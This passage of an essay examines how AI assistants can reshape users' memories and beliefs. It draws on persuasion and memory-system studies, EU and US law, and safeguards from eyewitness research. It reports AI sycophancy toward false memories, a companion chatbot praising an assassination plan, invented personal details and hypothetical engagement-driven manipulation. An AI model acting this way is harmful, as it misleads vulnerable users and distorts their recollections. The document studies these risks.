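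Some effects of AI conversation may fade more slowly. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports a 400-person trial of conversations meant to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong. The gain was as large after two weeks as it was immediately after the conversations. Perhaps conclusions people reach by reflecting last longer than those someone argues them into. But two weeks is a short time, and a general attitude towards one's opinions may fade at a different rate from an opinion about a single policy.

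Premise 5 is therefore fairly hard to establish. A few minutes of argument can move a belief by 10 to 14 points out of 100, and most of that change disappears within months. Recall would make persuasion stronger if it made the change larger, longer-lasting or harder to correct.

### Facts do most of the work

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested which parts of a persuasive conversation matter. In the first experiment, an AI argued against conspiracy theories that people already believed, and belief fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Other changes made no clear difference, including warning people that the AI would try to change their minds and presenting the conversation as a debate. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six points or more,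 so it could have missed moderate ones.

In a second experiment, using GPT-5.2, a full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and an unrelated chat lowered it by 1.4. The single message had most of the effect of a full conversation, so the effect is hard to attribute to anything that builds up gradually as people talk.

Before the AI replied, everyone had to explain why they found the theory convincing, including any personal experiences that supported it. Most people rated their belief after explaining, but in one variation a group rated it before. Belief fell by about the same amount in both cases. This comparison can't show whether recalling their reasons made people easier to persuade, because both groups had given their reasons by the time the AI began to argue.

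In the 2025 experiments on British politics, researchers told some models to use deep canvassing, which means drawing out the user's views at length before arguing. This is closer to what journaling assistants do, since they also start by asking and listening. Deep canvassing worked less well than telling models only to be as persuasive as possible, which moved people by 8.3 points. The best strategy was to supply facts and evidence, which moved them by 10.6 points.

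In the 2026 study that compared AI with experts, human persuaders said that in 71 per cent of their conversations they relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These more personal conversations were no more persuasive than the rest.

Campaigners have also used recall itself. *Analogic perspective taking and attitudes toward political organizations* describes a technique in which the persuader shares a relevant experience and, without judging the listener, asks them to recall a similar one. A canvasser might ask someone about a time when others treated them as an outsider, then talk about immigrants. Earlier field experiments had found lasting reductions in prejudice after conversations that combined several kinds of storytelling. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, tested these kinds separately and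 found the strongest evidence for hearing about another person's experiences. This removes what had looked like the best real-world support for premise 5, although recalling one's own experiences may still have some effect.

None of these studies dealt with a question like whether Ruth's mother was distant. An AI can offer dozens of facts about immigration or the Kennedy assassination, but it knows only what Ruth has told it about her mother. If an AI persuades through facts, it should be less persuasive about her family until she supplies some. Recall could then make the assistant more persuasive by giving it those facts, without making Ruth's memory any easier to change. A test of premise 5 has to separate these two effects.

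### Twenty minutes about a breakup

The closest thing to a trial of persuasion through recall is *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), which tested a chatbot called *overit*. Its design drew on reconsolidation theory and on cognitive therapy, in which people examine the evidence for a distressing belief and look for a fairer one. The researchers recruited 254 adults in the United States and Britain, whose breakups had happened an average of 18 months earlier. They randomly assigned 121 to one session with the chatbot and 133 to a comparison group that only filled in surveys.

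A session usually lasted about 20 minutes and had four phases:

1. The chatbot asked what had happened and how the person felt, listening for beliefs such as "I'm not good enough".
2. It picked out at least one such belief and went through the evidence for and against it.
3. It asked "what if" questions and offered other explanations for events the person had interpreted badly.
4. It helped the person put into words what now seemed different, then closed the conversation.

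At each turn, the system called Claude Sonnet 4.5 twice, once to write the reply and once to check progress, such as whether the person had seriously considered a different interpretation. Menzel and colleagues separated the two jobs because language models tend to be sycophantic, and a model that has to comfort and challenge someone at the same time usually just comforts them.

The chatbot could not move past the second phase until the checking call found that it had identified a "core limiting belief". This makes sense for people who have such a belief, but someone who was simply sad might be pressured to come up with one, much as some therapy clients were pressured to recall a memory that their therapists were sure they had repressed.

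Participants rated their distress on a 16-item questionnaire at the start, after a week and after about 36 days. Both groups started at similar levels, 35.3 points with the chatbot and 36.0 without it. The table shows how far distress had fallen among those who answered each time.

| | Chatbot | Surveys only | Difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 7 days | 9.2 points (79 people) | 3.7 points (92 people) | 5.6 points | −0.70 |
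| After about a month | 9.8 points (82 people) | 7.3 points (91 people) | 2.6 points | −0.26 |

Menzel and colleagues planned the seven-day comparison in advance and added the later one as an exploratory follow-up. They calculated d by dividing the difference by how much people's changes in distress varied. Dividing by how much distress itself varied at the start, which is also common, would give about −0.5 after a week. Either way, the difference is substantial for one short conversation. Menzel and colleagues cite a review of 415 trials of single-session treatments that found an average effect of −0.25. They also warn that small trials without an active comparison tend to exaggerate effects.

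About a third of the participants did not answer the one-week follow-up, 35 per cent in the chatbot group and 31 per cent in the other group. People who disliked the chatbot or felt worse may have been less inclined to return. If everyone who dropped out had stayed as distressed as at the start, the difference between the groups would have been about 3.5 points instead of 5.6. The benefit probably isn't just a result of dropouts, but its size is uncertain.

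### Why the trial doesn't show reconsolidation

The comparison group did not talk to anyone. The chatbot group described a painful event, received sympathetic replies, spent 20 minutes thinking about what it meant and had reason to expect to feel better. Any of these could reduce distress. Only the chatbot group saw their questionnaire result as a "recovery score" before the session, which might have influenced how they answered the same questions a week later. To learn whether challenging beliefs made the difference, researchers would need to compare this chatbot with one that only listened and sympathised.

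The trial also measured distress, not memory. Nobody asked participants, before and after the session, what had happened in the relationship, so their memories of the facts may or may not have changed. One participant said afterwards, "I had been carrying the blame for my failed relationship". This could be a new interpretation of the same memories. The new interpretation might be fair or just flattering, since the chatbot had heard only one side.

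People who reported a sudden insight after the session improved more over the next week, and in the researchers' statistical model, insight accounted for about a third of the chatbot's effect. Menzel and colleagues consider this compatible with reconsolidation, because an insight might reflect the mismatch that the theory requires. But they did not control who had an insight, and people already close to recovery may be more likely to have one. They call their measure of insight a rough proxy and acknowledge that ordinary reappraisal might explain the whole result.

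The trial also could not test whether timing matters, as reconsolidation theory predicts. Every participant in the chatbot group recalled the breakup and heard the alternative interpretations in the same session. Nobody heard the interpretations without recalling the breakup first, or a day after recalling it, when the memory should have become stable again.

### The gap after a month

Distress kept falling in both groups, so the smaller difference after a month does not show that the chatbot's effect wore off. Among the 150 people who answered both times, distress fell by a further 1.5 points in the chatbot group and 2.6 points in the comparison group. Menzel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have sped up a recovery that was going to happen anyway. The chatbot group also had less distress left to reduce.

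The change in who answered seems to have mattered even more. The difference between the groups shrank by 3 points overall, from 5.6 to 2.6, but by only about 1.1 points among the people who answered both times. The remaining 1.9 points must come from the 21 people who answered only after a week and the 23 who answered only after a month. With groups this small, a few unusual people could account for much of the apparent decline.

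According to Menzel and colleagues, reconsolidation predicts a lasting change because the updated memory replaces the original, whereas after ordinary reappraisal the old feelings may return once people stop applying the new interpretation. The absence of a relapse fits reconsolidation, but it doesn't count against reappraisal, which can also have lasting effects, as it did for two months in Speer and colleagues' study. Even if the comparison group eventually caught up completely, that would not refute reconsolidation, because the treated group's memories could have changed permanently while the comparison group reached the same level of distress by another route.

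For Ruth, the trial is better evidence about reappraisal than about recall. It suggests that people may feel differently about an important part of their lives for at least a week after an AI leads them through reappraising it, but it can't show how much of that change depends on their having just recalled it.

### An experiment with a cooking class

Menzel and colleagues propose varying both recall and timing. Such a study could also test premise 5 if it measured memory and belief as well as distress.

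A study could use the same basic design as the proposed test of assistants and false memories, but with a persuasive text instead of a plain account of the event. Suppose the event is a live online cooking class. Three weeks later, half the participants describe the class to an AI system and half talk to it about something else. Everyone then reads the same short text, either immediately or a day later. The text argues that the teacher neglected the beginners and includes one harmless error about something she did. Four weeks after reading it, participants say what happened in the class and what they think of the teacher, and decide whether to book another class with her. The researchers then explain the error and its purpose.

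Four more groups would follow the same schedule but read a neutral text, because describing the class might itself change people's opinion of the teacher. Everyone who gets the persuasive text must get the same one. If the AI wrote it after hearing someone's description, the people who had recalled the class would get a better-informed argument, and recall would appear to make them more persuadable.

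Researchers could study that advantage separately by borrowing from the design of *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the AI received summaries of the earlier conversations, another received a summary of a survey the person had completed beforehand, and a third received neither. How close people felt to the AI and how useful they found it changed mainly because they kept using it, whichever version they had. In the cooking experiment, people could similarly complete a questionnaire straight after the class, which would give the AI personal details without making them recall the class again just before the argument.

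The main accounts predict different results. The table compares each change of opinion with that of people who read the same text without first recalling the class.

| Account | Opinion if the text comes at once | Opinion if it comes a day later | Memory after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall adds nothing | Same change | Same change | Same accuracy |
| Reconsolidation | Larger change | Same change | More likely to include the error |
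| Attention to the text | Larger change | Slightly larger or the same | Often includes both the error and the true detail |
| Reappraisal | Possibly larger change | As large as when the text comes at once | Facts unchanged |
| Protection through practice | Smaller change | Smaller change | More accurate |

The reconsolidation and attention explanations predict similar changes in opinion, so the timing alone might not distinguish them. Testing some people on the same day would help, because the effects of reconsolidation should take time to appear, while people who had read the text more carefully should remember the error straight away. The researchers could also underline the important sentences for some of the people who had not recalled the class. If underlining produced the same extra change, as coloured and underlined text did in Thomas and colleagues' experiment, extra attention would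 be enough to explain the effect of recall.

The delayed groups pose a difficulty because a text about the class also reminds people of it, and its criticism of the teacher might surprise them. A defender of reconsolidation could say the text reopened the memory by itself, even in people who had not recalled the class beforehand. The researchers would have to state in advance whether they expected this. If they expected it, the experiment could still measure what deliberate recall added, but equal results in all the groups would no longer count against reconsolidation.

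Researchers could also correct the text at the end and measure opinions again. In the conspiracy experiments, people who learned that the AI had misled them could reject their new beliefs because they knew where the arguments had come from. But someone who thought she remembered the teacher ignoring a beginner might keep her low opinion of him even after learning that the text was unreliable. That would be an important effect of recall, even if recall had not made the original change in opinion any larger.

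The experiment would have to be much larger than the breakup trial, which had 254 people. Suppose the text normally shifts opinions by 10 points, and recalling the class just beforehand raises this to 14. If people's changes of opinion varied as much as they did in the first *Just the Facts* experiment, the researchers would need about 850 people in each of the four groups reading the persuasive text to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 40 per cent of the difference remained after four weeks, they would need more than 20,000 people across the four groups to have the same chance of detecting it then.

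## Telling manipulation from error and from therapy

An AI system that changes how Ruth sees her past may be manipulating her, making a mistake or helping her. Four invented cases help tell these apart.

- **Therapy assistant:** Ruth blames herself for not visiting a friend before he died. The assistant tells her that it will suggest other ways of looking at this, then asks whether she could have known how ill he was.
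- **Memoir assistant:** It adds the sentence about her mother waiting in the car, which it made up.
- **Journal:** A drinks company secretly pays a journaling app to ask about happy memories that might involve its lemonade. The app asks Ruth what she used to drink on the cabin porch.
- **Support chatbot:** It keeps returning to the school concerts her father missed, because people who talk about grievances stay in the app longer.

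### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally steers someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in that person's decision-making, and the person doesn't know this and couldn't easily find out. Persuasion is open, and so is coercion, since people usually know when someone is threatening them. Lying is one form of manipulation on this definition, but a manipulator can also influence people's desires or choose how to frame true information.

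The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) objects that manipulation need not be hidden, since nagging and guilt trips seem manipulative although everyone can see them happening. Susser and colleagues reply that these are usually failed attempts at hidden influence. The reply works for some guilt trips but not for a teenager who openly nags for a new phone.

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this covers little beyond subliminal messages and hypnosis. If it includes every influence that isn't an argument, it also covers frightening pictures of what smoking does to people, which few would call manipulative. The idea also fits false memories badly, because if Ruth concludes from the afternoon in the car that her mother was distant, she is reasoning, but from a false premise. The philosopher Massimo Renzo has a version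 that fits better, in which manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have.

Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that manipulation works through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This account covers both tricks and pressure, but doesn't explain what they have in common. With an assistant that prompts recall, the weakness might be grief, loneliness or the ordinary habit of trusting one's own memory.

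| Case | Hidden influence | Interference with reasoning | Deception or playing on a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy assistant | No, Ruth knows the aim | No, if its suggestions are fair | No, unless it uses her grief to push her |
| Memoir assistant | No, nobody intends it | Not intentionally | A false detail, but no intent to deceive |
| Journal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Support chatbot | Yes, if its makers planned it | Yes, if its makers planned it | Yes, if its makers planned it |

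The therapy assistant passes because it is open about what it is doing. Making Ruth feel better would not be enough, since the Encyclopedia points out that manipulation can be wrong even when it benefits the person. If the assistant secretly always chose the most flattering interpretation, she might feel better but would have a less accurate view of what happened. Her agreement to the session would not be enough either, because a chatbot that has to find a harmful belief before it can move on, like the one in the breakup trial, might still push her to accept one.

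The memoir assistant has made an error. The company that makes it would be more to blame if the company learned about the invented details and kept them because customers liked the drafts. That would be a serious carelessness with the truth, but it would not be manipulation, because the company would not be trying to make Ruth believe anything in particular about her mother.

In the journal case, everything Ruth remembers may be true, but the manipulation lies in who chose the question and why. Labelling the question as sponsored would let her take the advertiser's role into account when she answers. The label might not help her in a shop a month later, when she remembers the lemonade fondly but has forgotten that an advertiser brought it up. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often lost track of which ideas had come from an AI within about a week, and they might forget a sponsor as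 easily.

Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, discusses a similar thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Clowes. A man called Otto relies on an app to remember his favourite places in New York. After an upgrade, the app gives him a list of generally popular places instead, and he follows it without noticing the change. Susser and colleagues cite a real episode from 2017, when an Australian newspaper revealed internal Facebook documents about the company's alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this to target advertisements. The episode concerned people's current moods, not their memories, and is evidence of a capability rather than of its use. In the experiments on AI and false memories, researchers deliberately planted the false details.

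The support chatbot is the hardest case because its makers may not have meant to make Ruth resent her father. They might have trained it to keep people talking, and it might have learned that asking about grievances does that. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation handles this case better than the others. Klenk holds that manipulators influence people without caring whether their method shows those people good reasons. The missed concerts might give Ruth a good reason to be angry with her father, but the chatbot would bring them up either way.

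A human therapist may also return to a grievance week after week, but a good one would stop if it wasn't helping. A chatbot trained in this way would continue until Ruth lost interest.

### Details that nobody asked for

The memoir assistant could make its error without an advertiser or a badly chosen training goal. A model can invent a detail about a user because it makes a paragraph read well, and it can also invent a past for itself. *Relational Positioning as a Measurable Risk Object* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave a model messages where a user described a personal experience and asked for a reply in kind. On about 40 per cent of turns, the model made up experiences of its own, including pets, a recent breakup and a working-class childhood. With a plain assistant prompt, it still did so on 22 per cent of turns, but an instruction not to claim a past almost eliminated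 the problem.

Such a reply could suggest a memory to Ruth without stating anything about her. If the assistant told her that its own mother used to wait in the car when it rained, she might start to wonder where her own mother had been. The experiment did not test whether an assistant's invented past affects what users remember.

### Agreeing with a doubtful memory

The error may also start with Ruth. Suppose she asks if the assistant remembers her story about the boat capsizing, when the boat never capsized and she never told such a story. A sycophantic assistant might say yes.

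In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to this kind of mistake. They created plausible but false versions of what people had said in long recorded conversations, then wrote 200 questions to see whether a model would reject the false versions or go along with them. Another model scored the answers from 0 (full agreement) to 100 (full resistance). Hu and colleagues tested each model without stored memories and with four systems that supplied information from the earlier conversations.

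| Model | Resistance without stored memories | Resistance with stored memories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 68 | 22–27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26 | 14–17 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37 | 17–27 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 19–26 |

All four models resisted false memories less when they could look up what the user had really said. Hu and colleagues found that the models gave stored memories, on average, more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after adjusting for length. A genuine note about rowing on the lake might therefore make a false story about capsizing seem familiar. That explanation is a guess, and newer models have since replaced all four. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that an assistant with a longer memory will be better at correcting its user.

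Agreement can also make people surer of a memory. Osler points out that when couples remember an event together, they correct each other but also reassure each other that this is how it happened. That reassurance is some evidence that the memory is right, because both of them were there. A chatbot can offer the same reassurance about a holiday even though it knows only what the user has told it.

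Osler's main real example involves a delusion rather than an ordinary memory. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a Replika companion chatbot that he was an assassin and planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot said it was impressed and called the plan "very wise". Police arrested Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle, where he was carrying a loaded crossbow, and clinicians judged that he had psychosis. The delusion was his own, and nobody can say how much the chatbot's replies contributed to what he did. Still, the case shows how far a system can go in affirming someone's account of himself, even when nobody designed it to deceive him.

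### How a remark becomes a fact

Assistants that remember earlier conversations often work from short notes, few of which users write themselves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 notes that ChatGPT had stored about 65 people, who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it for research. ChatGPT created 96 per cent of the notes without a request such as "remember" or "save" in the user's message.

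Most of the notes were reasonable. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each note with the user's history. It rated 77 per cent as stated or paraphrased by the user, 14 per cent as logical inferences, 5 per cent as weakly supported and 4 per cent as unsupported. For example, one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored the note "User likes Nirvana". The weakly supported and unsupported notes amount to roughly three per person, though some may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see.

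Dash and colleagues also report that 84 per cent of the notes are directly grounded in what users wrote, but they measured this by how many of a note's words also appear in the user's history. A false note can score well if it reuses the user's own words in a different arrangement. The history also included earlier notes, so one mistaken note could count as support for the next.

Other notes go further beyond what was said in the conversation. *MemGuard* (2026) gives "User has anxiety disorder" as an example of a note that a memory system might wrongly store. A support chatbot that relied on such a note could start treating someone's childhood as the origin of a disorder they don't have.

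Storing a remark can also remove the speaker's doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that turn conversations into factual notes. In the test conversations, someone mentioned in passing that an employee, Alice, was an administrator of a computer system. Alice later lost this role, but the products never received the conversation in which that happened. In all four sessions with each product, the product recorded as fact that she had become an administrator. An AI agent using the notes then wrongly approved 69 per cent of her requests with mem0 and 75 per cent with LangMem. When the correction came in the same conversation, both products updated their notes and the agent approved none of her requests.

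Kwon also gave five models the same false claim, that Alice was an administrator, in different words. When the note stated this flatly, the models approved up to 81 per cent of her requests, and for most of them the supposed source of the claim made little difference. When the note said she was "probably" an administrator, approvals fell to between 0 and 40 per cent. A system that stored remarks word for word preserved such doubt, while mem0 and LangMem turned tentative remarks into firm ones.

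Suppose Ruth had told her memoir assistant, "Mum may have stayed in the car, but I'm not sure." A note reading "Ruth's mother stayed in the car" would omit her uncertainty, the most important part of what she said. The assistant could later repeat the note to her as her own account, much as researchers in the blind implantation study misled people about their earlier answers. Kwon's small, constructed tests dealt with computer permissions, so they can't show how often this happens with family memories.

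A false note has the most influence when nothing contradicts it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) reports tests in which models could answer only from stored notes. When the notes contained only a false claim, the models stated it as fact 97 to 99 per cent of the time. When the notes also contained the true claim, the models gave only the false answer 15 per cent of the time and gave both answers another 29 per cent of the time. An assistant may well have several notes about Ruth's current job, but it is unlikely to have more than one about where her mother was on a particular afternoon in 1976.

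Ruth could try to find the note and delete it. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how well this works by giving ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika details about invented people in June and July 2026. On average, the notes visible to users contained about 20 per cent less personal information than the assistants had stored. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the information. Even a user who checks her notes carefully might therefore miss the one that is misleading her.

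### The European ban and its test of harm

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation by AI systems, whether or not anyone intended it. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

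1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques are meant to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect. They must substantially reduce someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

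Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission suggests judging whether it is significant by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time and whether it can be reversed. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and authorities have to judge each case on its facts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine at 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission argues that the ban should be read narrowly because the fines are so heavy.

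A July 2026 amendment to the Act rolled back nothing already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. From 2 December 2026, it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Neither ban affects the four cases.

The ban would almost certainly not cover the memoir assistant. The Commission accepts that a system which incidentally generates false information may not be using deceptive techniques, particularly if its maker has warned users and built in safeguards. The sentence about the car also hasn't led Ruth to make a harmful decision. The exception is weaker for systems intended for sensitive areas such as health. If a therapy assistant falsely told Ruth that she had promised to visit her dying friend, its maker would have a weaker claim to the exception.

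The open therapy assistant should be lawful, because the ban does not cover ordinary persuasion. But its maker's good intentions wouldn't exempt it if it caused serious harm. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. The ban could apply if someone had a heart attack as a result, even though the maker only wanted to improve people's health.

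The journal meets the condition about techniques but probably does not meet the one about harm, because buying lemonade one would not otherwise have bought is hardly a significant loss. That could change if the sponsor sold high-interest loans and the journal kept asking Ruth about times when she had felt rich. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation, and the Commission mentions selling expensive medical treatments to older people with reduced cognitive capacities. Many users of memoir services are old, but this ban would apply to them only if a company exploited a vulnerability due to their age.

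The support chatbot is the most likely to fall under the ban. The Commission says that psychological harm can accumulate, and that the ban covers systems that learn manipulative behaviour without anyone intending it. One of its examples is a companion app that makes people emotionally dependent on it. The Commission also says that grievances and loneliness are too general to count as a social or economic vulnerability, but that exploiting them may still fall under the main ban on manipulation. A regulator would still have to connect the chatbot's questions to a harmful decision, such as Ruth cutting off contact with her father. That would be difficult if the concerts really happened and she had other reasons to be angry.

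EU consumer law sets a lower threshold because it does not require significant harm. It prohibits unfair practices that are likely to lead an average consumer to make a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The Commission notes that even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The law would probably cover the journal's secretly sponsored question, even if Ruth really did drink that lemonade at the lake. It could also cover the memoir service if the company had sold it with a false promise that every detail would come from the customer.

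### State chatbot laws and consumer protection in America

Several American states passed laws on therapy and companion chatbots in 2025, but these mostly regulate types of product rather than manipulation. Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. The therapy assistant could not operate there on its own as a therapy service, even though it is the easiest of the four cases to defend. The law would not normally affect a memoir service, which doesn't claim to offer therapy.

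Utah's law on mental-health chatbots comes closer to the journal case. It requires these chatbots to identify advertisements clearly and bars companies from using what people type to choose which products to advertise to them. But it covers only chatbots that a reasonable person would expect to provide therapy or help with a mental-health condition. A journaling app presented as a diary could fall outside it, even if people wrote about the same troubles there.

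The support chatbot fits New York's definition of an AI companion well. The definition covers systems that simulate a continuing relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about feelings and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Operators must respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. California has a similar law with additional protections for children. Neither of New York's requirements would stop the chatbot from asking about the concerts again, and Ruth already knows it isn't human.

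The Federal Trade Commission has broader powers over unfair or deceptive business practices, and it doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The journal's secret sponsorship would be a clear example. An invented sentence in a memoir usually wouldn't count as deceptive by itself, but advertising the book as entirely the customer's own memories could.

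The support chatbot would more likely raise a question of unfairness. The agency would have to show that the practice caused substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits did not outweigh the injury. The company could reply that Ruth was free to change the subject or close the app. The agency's best evidence might be the company's own tests, if they showed the company knew the questions kept people talking and left them feeling worse.

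## Safeguards and the evidence for them

None of these laws would have kept the sentence about the car out of Ruth's memoir, but the company that makes the assistant could have, by changing how the assistant asks questions, what it stores and what it may add. Most of the evidence on such measures comes from research on witnesses, because the police have long had to get detailed accounts from people without supplying the details themselves.

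### Asking without leading

Police forces widely use the Cognitive Interview, a method that Geiselman and colleagues developed to help witnesses remember more. As Gomes and colleagues describe it, the interviewer asks witnesses to picture the scene and recall how they felt, then report everything they remember, including details that seem trivial. The self-administered interview takes witnesses through the same steps without an interviewer and also tells them not to guess.

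An assistant could do all of this. It could ask Ruth what she remembers of the day at the lake and what happened next, and tell her that "I don't know" is a good answer. An open question gives her no false detail to adopt. Telling her not to guess is especially useful when the assistant asks for sights and sounds, because people can easily imagine those.

Even a good interview can leave people more open to false details they hear afterwards. In *Misleading Suggestions can Alter later Memory Reports even Following a Cognitive Interview* (2014), people watched a video of a crime and then had a Cognitive Interview, recalled the video freely or did an unrelated task. The interview produced more accurate details than free recall in the same amount of time. Everyone then heard a narrative containing false details. Those who had the interview went on to report more of these false details than those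 who did the unrelated task.

Writing an early account doesn't reliably protect people on its own either. In *The efficacy of the Self-Administered Interview in minimising the misinformation effect* (Bird, Wiener and Attard-Johnson, 2024), 141 people watched a three-minute reconstruction of a burglary. Some then completed the self-administered interview, some wrote down whatever they remembered and some did neither. One to two weeks later, everyone read an account with false details and took a multiple-choice test. Neither kind of early account made people less susceptible to the false details, although Gabbert and colleagues had found that the self-administered interview did.

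Open questions therefore prevent the errors that leading questions would cause, but they can't make up for invented details in a draft. Their drawbacks for the user are minor. The conversation may take longer, the first draft will have more gaps, and some people find "Tell me about that holiday" harder to answer than a specific question.

### The first account and the draft

Before it writes anything, the assistant could save a dated copy of Ruth's own words and never change it. This would address source confusion, because she could check whether a detail came from her. It would also keep the assistant's inventions out of its later questions if it worked from this copy and not from the draft.

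The record also has to keep her doubts, in her own words. Adding a label such as "unverified" to an unhedged statement is a poor substitute, because Kwon found that models often ignored the label.

No one seems to have tested whether keeping the original account prevents false memories in people who use memoir or journaling apps. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers altered people's earlier answers and handed them back. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, almost everyone noticed or corrected at least one of three changes. People can evidently catch some changes to their own accounts from memory, and a copy of the original would let them check the rest.

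Having both versions available may not be enough. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* points out that some people go along with a false detail even when they can consult both the original material and the later account while answering. They may notice the contradiction and still not trust their own memories. It would help if the app showed Ruth which details she supplied and which the assistant added, so that she didn't have to compare two long texts.

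The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A company would hold recordings of Ruth talking about her parents for years, and her relatives never agreed to that. She should be able to delete them, but then she couldn't check the book against them. The recordings also show only what she said on a certain date, and that may have been wrong.

### Marking what the assistant added

Marking AI-written sentences also addresses source confusion. Zindulka and colleagues showed why people might need such marks, but they tested only unaided memory, not whether marks help. They describe two writing tools. HaLLMark keeps a history of the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb gives human and AI ideas different colours. HaLLMark's designers wanted to help writers with accountability and ownership, and did not consider what writers would remember.

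The app should mark details that have no source in Ruth's account. Marking every AI-written sentence would help her little, because the assistant wrote up almost all of her memories and nearly the whole book would be marked. The mark should stay when she rewrites the sentence, since the detail still came from the assistant. She would probably want a clean copy for her children, so the app could keep the marks in a separate version.

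Often the assistant doesn't need to add the detail. If it can detect that Ruth never mentioned her mother, it can leave the mother out of the paragraph or ask an open question about who else was there. Marks are more useful when it can't reliably determine whether Ruth mentioned a detail.

### Confirming only what the assistant can know

Suppose Ruth asks whether her mother really stayed in the car. The assistant can't know. It can tell her whether and when she mentioned this before, but it shouldn't say that her memory is right.

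This rule exists because feedback can change how people judge their memories. *The eyewitness post identification feedback effect 15 years later* pools experiments in which witnesses identified a suspect and then heard something suggesting that they had been right or wrong. The feedback distorted their later reports of how certain they had been, how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid. An assistant that praised Ruth for remembering the car could similarly make her think she had always been sure. These experiments concerned identifications, not childhood memories, so they support the rule only indirectly.

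Disputing a memory can distort it just as confirming it can, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that she is wrong either, unless it has evidence such as her own earlier account. Withholding judgment can feel cold to someone who is grieving or upset, but an assistant can respond to a person's feelings without vouching for the facts, for example by saying that the afternoon sounds lonely.

### Warnings have to come in time

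Blank and Launay (2014), in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies in which researchers warned people after they had encountered false details, just before the memory test. On average, the warnings more than halved the misinformation effect and barely harmed people's memory of other details. But Higham (2017) points out that warnings eliminated the effect in some studies and left it strong in others.

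Some warnings seem to work better than others. Blank and Launay found that warnings worked best when they told people why the researchers had given them false information, although only three studies had tested this. Loftus and colleagues report that warnings about particular details work much better than general ones. A notice on every screen that AI can make mistakes is a very general warning. Telling Ruth that the assistant fills gaps with plausible guesses, and that she never mentioned her mother, would explain the error and give her a specific detail to check.

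Warnings can also counteract the extra suggestibility that comes from recalling an event before hearing a misleading recap of it. Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010), in *Testing promotes eyewitness accuracy with a warning*, repeated the experiment with 80 students, using the television series *24*. After the recap, they told half the students that no one had been able to check its accuracy and that they should answer only from what they had seen in the episode. Wulff, Karanian and colleagues (2025), in *Timing of pre-retrieval warnings matters in reducing memory errors*, gave almost the same warning to people who had watched a burglary in a French film the day before hearing the recap. The table shows the percentage of false details people later reported.

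| When the warning came | Recalled the film first: no warning | Recalled the film first: warning | Did not recall it first: no warning | Did not recall it first: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the recap, everything in one session | 48% | 20% | 30% | 19% |
| Soon after the recap, film seen a day earlier | 58% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
| A day after the recap, film seen two days earlier | 51% | 37% | 21% | 20% |

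In the 2010 experiment, the warning removed the extra suggestibility. It also raised accuracy on the changed details from 28 to 69 per cent among students who had recalled the episode first, so most of the true details were still in memory. In Wulff and colleagues' first experiment, the warning had a smaller but still clear benefit.

Wulff and colleagues found no significant benefit when the warning came a day late. They suggest that the memory of the film may have reconsolidated with the false details in it, but acknowledge that their experiment can't separate this from other explanations. The experiment also doesn't show that late warnings are useless, because with only about 30 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. People who had recalled the film first still reported 14 percentage points fewer false details after a warning.

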